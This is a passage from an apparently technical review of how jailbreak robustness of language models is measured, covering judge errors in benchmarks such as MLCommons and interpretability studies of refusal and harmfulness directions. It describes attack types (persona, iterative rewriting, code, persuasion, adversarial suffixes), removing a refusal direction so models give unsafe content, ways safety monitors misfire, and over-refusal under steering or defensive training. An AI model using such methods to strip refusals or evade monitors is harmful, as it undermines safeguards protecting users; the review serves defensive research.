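One remedy is clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends for questions that come in related groups. These treat each group, here a request with all its attacks, as the independent unit. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence interval methods can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points, including for grouped questions. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate baseline for each request. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used one because it had scored the same items under several strategies.

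MLCommons has this problem in version 1.0, which has just 24 seeds (original plain requests) per hazard. Maple and colleagues did not publish each model's results by hazard, partly because there were so few seeds and partly because they could not yet calculate margins of error that include the judge's mistakes.

### Floors, ceilings and the choice of requests

The plain rates for each hazard come from 24 seeds and eight models, or 192 responses. The 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crimes therefore represents three unsafe responses, and one more would have raised it to 2.08%. If the responses were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.5%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the eight models answered the same seeds. The 15-point gap for violent crimes is still much too large for chance in the plain rate alone to explain.

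The plain rate also limits the possible size of a gap. An attack could have lowered the unsafe rate by at most 1.56 points for violent crimes and 20.31 points for sexual content, so a large negative gap was possible only for hazards on which the models already failed fairly often. Similarly, if a model refuses 62% of plain prompts, an attack can lower its refusal rate by at most 62 points.

Differences and ratios can rank the same gaps in opposite orders. Attacks raised the unsafe rate for child sexual exploitation from 5.21% to 14.78%, and for non-violent crimes from 8.85% to 20.45%. The increase was two points larger for non-violent crimes, but the rate for child sexual exploitation grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with 2.3 for non-violent crimes. Neither measure is always right, because the difference shows how many more responses become unsafe, while the ratio is more sensitive to the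 loss of a very reliable refusal.

Choosing requests by whether the model refused them can create a gap by itself. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 requests 80% of the time, and researchers keep only the 800 or so that it refuses on a first run. If they use that run to measure the plain refusal rate, the rate will be 100%. An attack that does nothing would then seem to lower it by 20 points, because the model would still refuse each request only 80% of the time on a second run. To avoid this, researchers can choose the requests with one set of responses and measure the plain rate with another.

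MLCommons measured its plain rates afresh, but its screening still affected them. It kept a seed only if at least two of the 12 screening models responded unsafely, so every seed had an initial unsafe rate of at least 16.7%. In the benchmark, the eight tested models responded unsafely to only 11.08% of the same seeds overall and 1.56% of those about violent crimes. The two groups of models may have differed in safety. Some prompts also probably passed the screening by chance or because the judge mislabelled safe responses, and these would tend to draw fewer unsafe responses when retested. MLCommons also preferred seeds that most screening models handled safely, which left more safe behaviour for an attack to remove.

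A test can also include requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether a model could do something rather than asking it to do it. Answering such a prompt is weak evidence about a model's refusal knowledge.

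The same problem affects comparisons between hazards. Researchers have no agreed way to ensure that requests about hate are as hard to handle safely as requests about violent crime. Differences between hazards in the MLCommons results may therefore partly reflect the seeds chosen for each hazard.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose p is the true share of unsafe responses. The judge also makes two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of unsafe responses that it labels safe. The unsafe rate that the benchmark should observe is

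observed rate = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)p.

The judge in MLCommons version 1.0 had a false-positive rate of 37.9% and a false-negative rate of 16.4% on responses labelled by people, so the formula becomes 37.9% + 0.457p, where p is the true unsafe rate. At these error rates, the judge would label 37.9% of responses unsafe even if all of them were safe. Yet the benchmark's observed unsafe rates were 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% for attacked ones. Solving the formula for the attacked prompts gives an impossible true unsafe rate of −42%.

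The benchmark paper does not include this calculation, but it follows from the published figures. The judge's error rates in the benchmark run must therefore have differed from those in the human-labelled set. If the judge was more likely to flag an unsafe response than a safe one, it must have flagged fewer than 18.65% of the safe responses to attacked prompts, which is less than half its false-positive rate in the human-labelled set.

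The published details suggest several reasons for the difference. MLCommons built the human-labelled set of 859 responses from 15 seeds, ten attacks and 12 models. The set may have included a larger share of confusing responses and fewer straightforward refusals than the benchmark run. It also lacked two attacks that MLCommons added later. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely on the final judgement (0.88). One person labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues found that the labels seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it, so a different selection of models could give different error rates.

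If the judge made mistakes at the same rates on plain and attacked prompts, the observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by (1 − FPR − FNR). At the error rates measured against human labels, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 9.

If the judge's error rates differ between plain and attacked prompts, it can report a gap where none exists. Suppose 10% of responses to both versions are unsafe, and the judge misses 10% of those. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to plain prompts and 12% of safe responses to attacked ones, it will report unsafe rates of 10.8% and 19.8%. This hypothetical gap of 9 points is slightly larger than the 7.57 points in version 1.0. MLCommons did not publish separate error rates for plain and attacked prompts, so readers can't tell how much of its overall gap comes from the judge.

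There is good evidence that judges are less accurate on attacked prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) checked a widely used judge, WildGuard, against their own labels of whether responses were refusals. After weighting the sample to match the full set, they found WildGuard was right about 84% of the time on two sources of attacked prompts and between 90% and 94% of the time on five other sources. Most of its mistakes on attacked prompts were refusals that it labelled non-refusals.

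Across the 150 small models in the study, correcting for WildGuard's false positives lowered the average non-refusal rate on attacked prompts from 52.8% to 27.8%. In an earlier batch of 12 models, the corrected rates for attacked prompts were between 27% and 30%, while WildGuard's uncorrected rates for plain harmful prompts were between 22% and 30%. The plain rates also need some correction, and the two sets contain different requests, so these figures do not give a true gap. But they suggest that judge error could account for much of the raw difference of roughly 20 points.

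*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported even worse results for four judges, whose average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. People labeled 6,642 responses to plain and attacked prompts, but only ones that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals that judges label easily, so accuracy over all responses should be higher. The study gives strong evidence of false alarms but cannot show how often the judge that did the flagging missed harmful responses.

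Judge errors can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by simple rules, but 64% and 36% when scored by a ChatGPT judge. Using the same judge for both models does not solve the problem, because the judge may make different mistakes on each model's responses. The researchers recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

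Researchers can correct for known errors by rearranging the earlier formula:

p = (observed rate − FPR)/(1 − FPR − FNR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for this estimate that includes uncertainty from both the test responses and the human-labelled responses. In one of its examples, the judge mislabels 30% of one class and 10% of the other, and narrowing the interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test responses.

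The correction works poorly when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on each. The impossible result for MLCommons shows that this assumption can fail badly. For a resilience gap, the safest approach is to label random samples of plain and attacked responses separately and correct each rate before subtracting.

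### Non-refusals and harmful help

The measured success rate depends on how success is defined, even if the judge makes no errors. Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrases. Such a response can still be vague, irrelevant or wrong. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues, addressed this by also scoring how specific and convincing a response was. Maple and colleagues summarise its argument as a warning that yes-or-no measures can overstate an attack's success when the response gives little useful harmful information.

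Later studies still use different standards for which responses count as harmful. MLCommons's standard differs from FAR.AI's, and the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

In the invented 200-request example, the model did not refuse 80 of the attacked prompts. Suppose 30 of those responses gave usable harmful help, 30 attempted to help but were unusable, and 20 were off topic. The attack success rate would be 40% if any non-refusal counted, 30% if any attempt to help counted, and 15% if the help had to be usable.

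The right definition depends on the question. Usable help is the best measure of what an attacker gains. A useless attempt still matters for refusal robustness because it shows that the model tried to do something it had previously refused. An off-topic response is harder to interpret, since the model may not have understood the request. A confusing wrapper could also make the model's answers worse, so a test that counts only usable help would overstate how robust its refusals are. Reporting refusals, attempts and usable help separately avoids this problem.

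### Small and negative gaps

A small or negative gap is a good result only if the model recognised the attacked request and refused it. Maple and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between the possible explanations from their results. The following table lists checks that could help.

| Explanation | What happens under attack | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Real robustness | The model recognises the harmful request and declines it | Put a harmless request in the same wrapper, which the model should answer |
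| The model cannot decode the prompt | It gives a confused or irrelevant response | Encode a harmless request in the same way and see if the model understands it |
| The judge cannot decode the response | The model gives harmful content in a form that the judge labels safe | Have a person decode and score the response |
| The model rejects the wrapper itself | It refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak | Put a harmless request in the same wrapper, which the model will also refuse |

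These explanations have different consequences for safety. A model that rejects wrappers may resist familiar jailbreaks but fail against new ones, and it may refuse legitimate requests for fiction or translation. A model that can't decode a prompt may become more vulnerable as its abilities improve. If the judge is wrong, the model may already be giving harmful responses. MLCommons excluded an attack for this reason, but smaller problems of the same kind could remain.

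Chance can also produce a negative gap, and may explain the −2.64 points for sexual content. The plain unsafe rate for that hazard comes from 39 of 192 responses and has a standard error of about 2.9 points, even if the responses are treated as independent. The gap is smaller than that error alone, so the results give no good reason to think that attacks made the models safer on sexual content.

### What one trained model shows about a method

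These problems all concern measuring a single model. Researchers often want to conclude something broader, such as that one kind of training data or safety training makes models more robust. To do that, they need to know how much the result would change if they trained the model again.

Chang and colleagues tested this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, giving each of the three a different random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. They then made two versions of each of these 75 models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. They sent every final model the same 3,212 attacked prompts, collected 20 responses to each and measured how often the model did not refuse.

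They then compared pairs of models by correlating these rates across prompts, after correcting for the noise from using only 20 responses. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked relatively well or badly on both models.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---:|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different seed | 0.811 |
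| Neither the pretraining data nor the run | 0.779 |

Most of the drop in correlation came from a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Even with the same seed, three runs had an average correlation of only 0.844, because small differences in GPU calculations build up during training.

Rankings of attacks were also unstable. The prompts included 91 attack templates, each combined with harmful requests to make 5 to 24 prompts. The best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the data. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each template had so few prompts. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25% of pairs with different seeds, compared with 2% of pairs from the same run.

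The choice of training data had more influence on how often models failed than on which prompts succeeded. It accounted for about half of the variation in average non-refusal rates. Even so, researchers who compared two datasets using one model from each would rank the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each dataset. A single model's average rate estimated the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 points. The difference between two such models therefore has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and would need to be nearly 10 points to be clear evidence that one dataset was better. Training three models on each dataset would lower that threshold to about 5.5 points.

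Studies of safety training can apply two methods to the same pretrained model, which removes much of the variation between runs. But the result may not hold for another pretrained model, even one trained on the same data. A convincing study would apply both methods to several pretrained models, repeat the safety training with different seeds, and compare the methods within each one.

Plain prompts gave somewhat more consistent results. For the dataset that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, models from different pretraining runs had a correlation of 0.890 on plain harmful prompts and 0.814 on attacked ones. This suggests that retraining changes which attacks succeed more than which plain requests the model refuses. A single model may therefore be better evidence of the refusal knowledge a method produces than of the refusal robustness it produces.

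Judge errors probably do not explain the effect of the pretraining run. When the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, models from the same run still matched more closely than models from different runs. The effect also appeared with a second set of safety training data and in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. No one knows whether it is as large in the much bigger models that people use, since few organisations can afford to pretrain such a model several times to compare the results.

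## Internal measurements of harmfulness and refusal

Researchers look for signals of harm and refusal in a model's hidden states to find out whether the model recognised the harm in the attacked prompts it answered. The resilience gap cannot show this, even when it is measured accurately.

### Extracting, adding and removing a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting average hidden states, a method known as difference-in-means. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, used 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. For a given layer and token, the formula is

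r = (average harmful state) − (average harmless state).

Dividing r by its length gives a direction of length 1, written r̂.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 5) for harmful prompts and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The score of a state x, written x·r̂, is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in r̂ and adding the results. The average harmful state scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the average harmless state scores 2. A new prompt with the state (7, 1) scores 5, which is closer to the harmful average.

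Researchers can also change the state while the model is running. Adding the direction, often called steering, follows the formula

x′ = x + αr,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average harmless state (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), the average harmful state. Removing the direction follows

x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂.

For the new prompt, this gives (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), which scores 0. The part of the vector at right angles to the direction stays the same. A score of 0 is below the harmless average of 2, so removal moves a harmful prompt past the score of a typical harmless one.

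The usual way to compare two directions is by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and computed a candidate direction at every layer for each template token after the instruction. They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and, for each model, chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little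 effect on other behaviour. They chose the direction by its effect on the model's behaviour and did not test what it represents.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe content. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

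General damage to the models does not explain the lost refusals. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse.

Removal worked less well in some cases. The altered Llama 2 70B gave harmful responses to 62.9% of 159 test requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which here included safety guidelines), but to only 4.4% with it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) later replicated the experiment on different prompts and found that removal lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. A single direction thus accounts for much, but not all, of these models' refusal behaviour.

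Arditi and colleagues also compared plain and attacked prompts. The attack was an adversarial suffix, a string of text, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal signal was strong for the unchanged requests and stayed strong with the random suffix, so extra text alone does not suppress it. With the adversarial suffix, the signal fell to about the level of harmless requests, and the parts of the model that contributed most to it shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The analysis covers only one adversarial suffix and one small model.

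The weak signal could mean that the model no longer recognised the harm, or that it recognised the harm but would no longer refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They could not tell from their prompts, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so any direction that separates the two groups could reflect either harmfulness or refusal.

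### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal using plain harmful instructions that models accepted and plain harmless ones that models refused. For each instruction, the researchers checked whether the model's hidden state was closer to a cluster for refused harmful instructions or to one for accepted harmless instructions. From this comparison, they found that the states group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the whole prompt.

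Zhao and colleagues also measured the other template tokens and several tokens just before the end of the instruction. The instruction's last token was the only position where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in every model.

The clusters alone do not rule out another explanation, which the researchers raised. The state at the end of the prompt might still represent harmfulness, and an accepted harmful instruction might resemble harmless ones because the model wrongly classified it as harmless.

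To address this, they extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and compared its effects with those of the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so the directions could not be distinguished by counting refusals.

Asking whether a prompt could cause harm did distinguish them. In this reply-inversion test, the correct answer was "Certainly", a word of agreement, for a harmful instruction and "No", a word models often use when refusing, for a harmless one. The following table gives the typical answers Zhao and colleagues presented.

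| Instruction | Change to the hidden states | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the models refuse ordinary harmless requests, but made them answer "Certainly" in this test. Its effect thus depended on what the question meant, which is good evidence that it carries information about harm. Adding the refusal direction left the answer for harmless instructions unchanged, though the steering may have been too weak. For harmful instructions, it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which here means that the prompt is harmless. This result is more informative, because a direction that represented harm should have kept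 the answer at "Certainly".

One reader objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. On this view, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal, which weakens the claim that it controls refusal at all. The researchers confirmed that their "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers. They replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which seems mostly to be making the model produce words that express refusal in the context. If the question did not prescribe two answers, they would expect the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No".

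The objection does not undermine the contrast between the two directions, but it changes what a refusal score means. If the refusal direction partly encodes a tendency to produce certain words, a low score shows that the model is unlikely to open with a refusal, but not that it has assessed the request as acceptable.

Later work supports the separation in other models. Chua and colleagues found both directions in five model families, and the similarity between them varied by layer. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The harmfulness direction still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with average scores about five standard deviations apart.

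Models may differ in how strongly the harm signal affects refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detected harm in every language tested but refused unevenly across them. The change in hidden states that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm signal at every layer. When the researchers added the harm signal partway through the network, its effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. In Zhao and colleagues' models, by contrast, adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals.

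Some evidence also suggests that the harmfulness signal begins to form before safety training. An exploratory report, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, extracted directions from versions of a model saved during and after pretraining. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the finished chat model, much weaker than that of directions from any stage after pretraining.

### A detector based on the harmfulness signal

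Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The test included attacked prompts that had succeeded against the models. On persuasion attacks, which argue that the model should answer, Latent Guard with Qwen2 classified 75% of the prompts correctly, and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly.

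Qwen2 had complied with these prompts, yet for about three quarters of them, its internal state at the instruction still resembled that of a harmful request. This suggests that it failed because it lacked refusal robustness more than refusal knowledge, at least against persuasion attacks. Other classes of attack affect the signal differently.

A detector that flagged every prompt would score 100% on harmful ones, so Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless instructions that the models had wrongly refused. The Latent Guard detector did especially well on these. It should also keep working if someone trains the model to accept harmful requests, since this training barely changes the harmfulness signal. But a detector that relies on a single harmfulness direction could miss some kinds of harm, because the researchers found that this direction varies more between risk categories than the refusal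 direction does.

### One refusal direction or several

Difference-in-means gives only one direction for each layer and token, so it can easily miss others that also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful prompts and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any change that removal caused in responses to harmless prompts. On average, removing their directions lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

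They then searched for regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions where no weight is negative. With two basic directions, it is the wedge between them. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested the effect of removing each one. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

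A cone could still reflect just one mechanism. Even if two directions are at right angles, removing one can weaken the other in later layers, because each layer transforms and mixes the information it receives. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect, so they also required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged throughout the network. They found several directions that met this stricter condition almost exactly and still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once produced more harmful responses, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

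This is strong evidence for more than one mechanism, though the search may have favoured directions that imitate the effects of the difference-in-means direction. The researchers used that direction to generate the target responses, and then trained every direction to produce those same responses. They acknowledge that more varied targets might reveal other mechanisms.

Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 categories, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. Yet adding almost any of them made three models refuse most prompts, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording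 of the refusal. One direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while those from safety datasets produced warnings about harm or illegality.

At the strengths used in the main comparison, most refusal rates were above 90%, which left little room for differences between the directions. Removing the directions distinguished them better. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the most effective single-category direction reversed 14.1% of refusals in a shared set of prompts, while removing a direction extracted from all 11 categories together reversed 81.1%. In Qwen 7B, the figures were closer, at 73.5% and 87.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core of refusal features and that each adds features of its own.

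If refusal depends on several directions, an attack could weaken the one that researchers measure and leave others intact, or it could work through one that they did not measure. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may complicate this further. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal in a version of Llama 8B trained to reason.

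### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a prompt from the model's hidden states. The score along a difference-in-means direction works as a basic probe. If a probe predicts harmfulness accurately on new prompts, the hidden states contain information that correlates with harmfulness, but the model may not use that information when it generates its response.

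In the two-number example, suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first number is above 3.5, regardless of the second. The average harmful state is (5, 5) and the average harmless state is (2, 1), so a probe could separate the groups using only the second number. But changing that number would never affect whether the model refuses. A real model might compute such a number for another purpose, such as writing accurately about the topic.

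Suppose researchers remove the whole direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful state (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and the model no longer refuses because the first number is below 3.5. The test succeeds even though r̂ gives more weight to the second number, which the model ignores. A successful removal therefore shows that a direction overlaps with something the model uses, but not that the model uses the whole direction or that researchers have interpreted it correctly.

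Experiments on other tasks have found the same mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the point to Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 removed the information that probes had found and measured the effect on behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how important the information is to the task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing this information had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

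A state can also affect a model's output even when probes fail on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing some middle-layer states changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state does not affect the output.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass each hidden state through the same layers several times. Stopping early weakened refusal, but probes could read harmfulness almost fully after a single pass. In one model, a probe trained at that stage separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.960, where 1 is perfect. The refusal direction from the complete model scored 0.880 on the same states. Much of the information about harmfulness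 was present after one pass but did not yet lie along that direction.

Steering tests whether changing a signal is enough to change behaviour. A large change can create states that no ordinary prompt would produce, so researchers should also make an equally large change in a random direction and check that it has no similar effect. Steering can also show that a readable signal has little influence on behaviour. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the start of the response and found a direction that weakly predicted refusal, but adding it restored at most 7% of the lost refusals.

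Removing a signal tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it. If behaviour stays the same, the model may not use the signal, or it may have the same information along another direction. If behaviour changes, researchers still need to check that the removal did not simply damage the model. Restoring a signal that was lost under attack is a more specific test, provided that the model still answers harmless requests in the same attack wrapper.

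### When topic or wording misleads a probe

Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in more than harm. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and crimes and the harmless ones are about recipes and holidays, a probe can separate them by topic. It may then give a high harmfulness score to a history question about weapons and a low one to a dangerous request in ordinary language.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated why probes for harmful prompts often fail on new kinds of data. Simple classifiers that used only short sequences of words performed about as well as the probes. In controlled experiments, the researchers found that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical form of instructions. High accuracy on a standard dataset is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects harm itself.

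Blunt wording can have a similar effect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, on more and less explicit versions of requests with the same intent. The researchers calculated the average difference in hidden states between the versions and added it to the classifier's hidden states while it read other requests. The share it flagged as unsafe rose from 26% to 91%, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. A direction from 450 harmless prompts, which captured only explicitness, raised the share to 70% at the same strength and 96% at twice the strength.

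Plain requests tend to be blunt, while many attacks make the wording less direct. A lower harm score under attack may therefore reflect the change in wording, and researchers cannot conclude that the model stopped recognising the harm unless they have ruled this out.

Even a single token can dominate the measurement. Chang and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from 75 of their small models at the end of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues had identified. In 71 of those models, the identity of the last token explained the scores, so the direction could largely reflect how the instruction ended, for instance with a particular word or punctuation mark. Some other signal remained, since scores from models trained on the same data still correlated at 0.74 after the researchers adjusted for the last token, about as high as for the refusal direction.

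The problem may be less severe in larger models, and it does not explain why steering changed the answers in Zhao and colleagues' inversion test. Researchers can easily check for it by giving harmful and harmless instructions the same final token and matching them in topic, vocabulary and directness. If a probe still separates them, it is much more likely to be detecting harm.

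## Internal measurements under different kinds of attack

When an attack reverses a refusal, the internal signal of harm may remain strong or almost disappear. Zhao and colleagues' detector results suggest that persuasion often leaves the signal in place, but 2026 studies comparing several attacks show that not all attacks do.

### Persona, rewriting and code attacks

Chua and colleagues compared successful persona, rewriting and code attacks. The rewriting attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly, each time based on the target model's last response.

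They extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 plain harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones, at the token positions Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were similar around layer 12 and almost at right angles by layer 27 of 32. The main comparison uses layer 27, where an attack can lower one score without lowering the other.

In Llama, the persona attack lowered only the refusal signal, rewriting lowered only the harm signal, and the code attack lowered both. These patterns also appeared at layers other than 27. Rewritten prompts scored negative on the harmfulness direction at nearly every layer, lower than ordinary harmless prompts, while code prompts stayed near zero at every layer.

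The patterns were less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. Code prompts again looked like harmless ones, but persona and rewritten prompts kept moderate to high scores on both directions at the main layer. But when the researchers averaged scores layer by layer, rewritten prompts were on the negative side of the harmfulness direction in Qwen too, so this result depends on how the score is calculated.

### Signals that return during the response

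Chua and colleagues also looked for the two signals after the model had started to answer. They computed new directions for this from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of a response. The harmfulness direction was the difference between harmful and harmless responses, and the refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful responses. To get harmful responses to plain prompts, they removed the original refusal direction during generation.

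Under the persona and rewriting attacks, the harm and refusal signals returned in both Qwen and Llama. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to change a response already under way. Under the code attack, the harm signal rose only moderately. The refusal signal stayed near zero in Qwen and became negative in Llama's late layers.

When the harm signal returns, the model is also processing its own answer, so the signal may reflect harm in the text it has written rather than in the user's request. The researchers measured each attack at the token where its signals peaked, which shows that the signals appear but not that they last. They also did not test whether strengthening the late refusal signal would have stopped the answer.

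### Training the two signals to rise together

If attacks work by separating recognition from refusal, training a model to activate both signals together should make it more robust. Chua and colleagues tested this with a method they call HARC, for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For a harmful prompt, let h be the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the harmfulness direction, and r the same for the refusal direction, each at its own token. Training reduces the penalty

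max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r).

If h is 0.6 and r is 0.1, as might happen under a persona attack, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes the refusal score up. For harmless prompts, the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, r), which pushes both scores down to zero or below. The same penalties apply to the directions measured during the response.

The training also rewards refusals of harmful prompts and penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless ones. It adjusts only added parameters, which total about 1% of the size of the 8-billion-parameter model. Because training changes the hidden states, the researchers re-extracted the directions every 200 steps and blended them with the old ones.

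The two halves of the penalty are separate, so the formula doesn't force recognition to cause refusal. The method relies on the model learning to connect the two from receiving both signals together. After training, the two directions were much more similar in the targeted layers and the layers after them.

The table below shows how harmful the models' responses to 100 requests were under each attack. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average so that 0 is safest and 1 is most harmful. They call this an attack success rate, but it is not the share of attacks that succeeded. A result of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the responses scored 5 and the rest scored 1, or that every response scored 2.

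| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iterative rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Request as code | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| **Average** | **0.430** | **0.092** | **0.632** | **0.133** |

HARC barely weakened the code attack, as expected if the method can only strengthen an existing harm signal. After training, the internal states for persona and rewritten prompts had moved towards those for plain harmful prompts, while those for code prompts still resembled those for harmless ones. The behavioural tests did not include the persona attack, so the only evidence that HARC helps against it comes from internal measurements.

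Models trained with some other methods had lower harm scores but refused far more harmless requests. RepBend, which also reshapes hidden states, cut Qwen's average harm score to 0.019, but Qwen then refused every harmless prompt in both over-refusal tests. Training Llama on pairs of safe and unsafe responses cut its average to 0.067 and its score under the code attack to 0.157, but it then refused 48.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful requests. With HARC, Llama refused 3.5% of these prompts, down from 10.9% before training.

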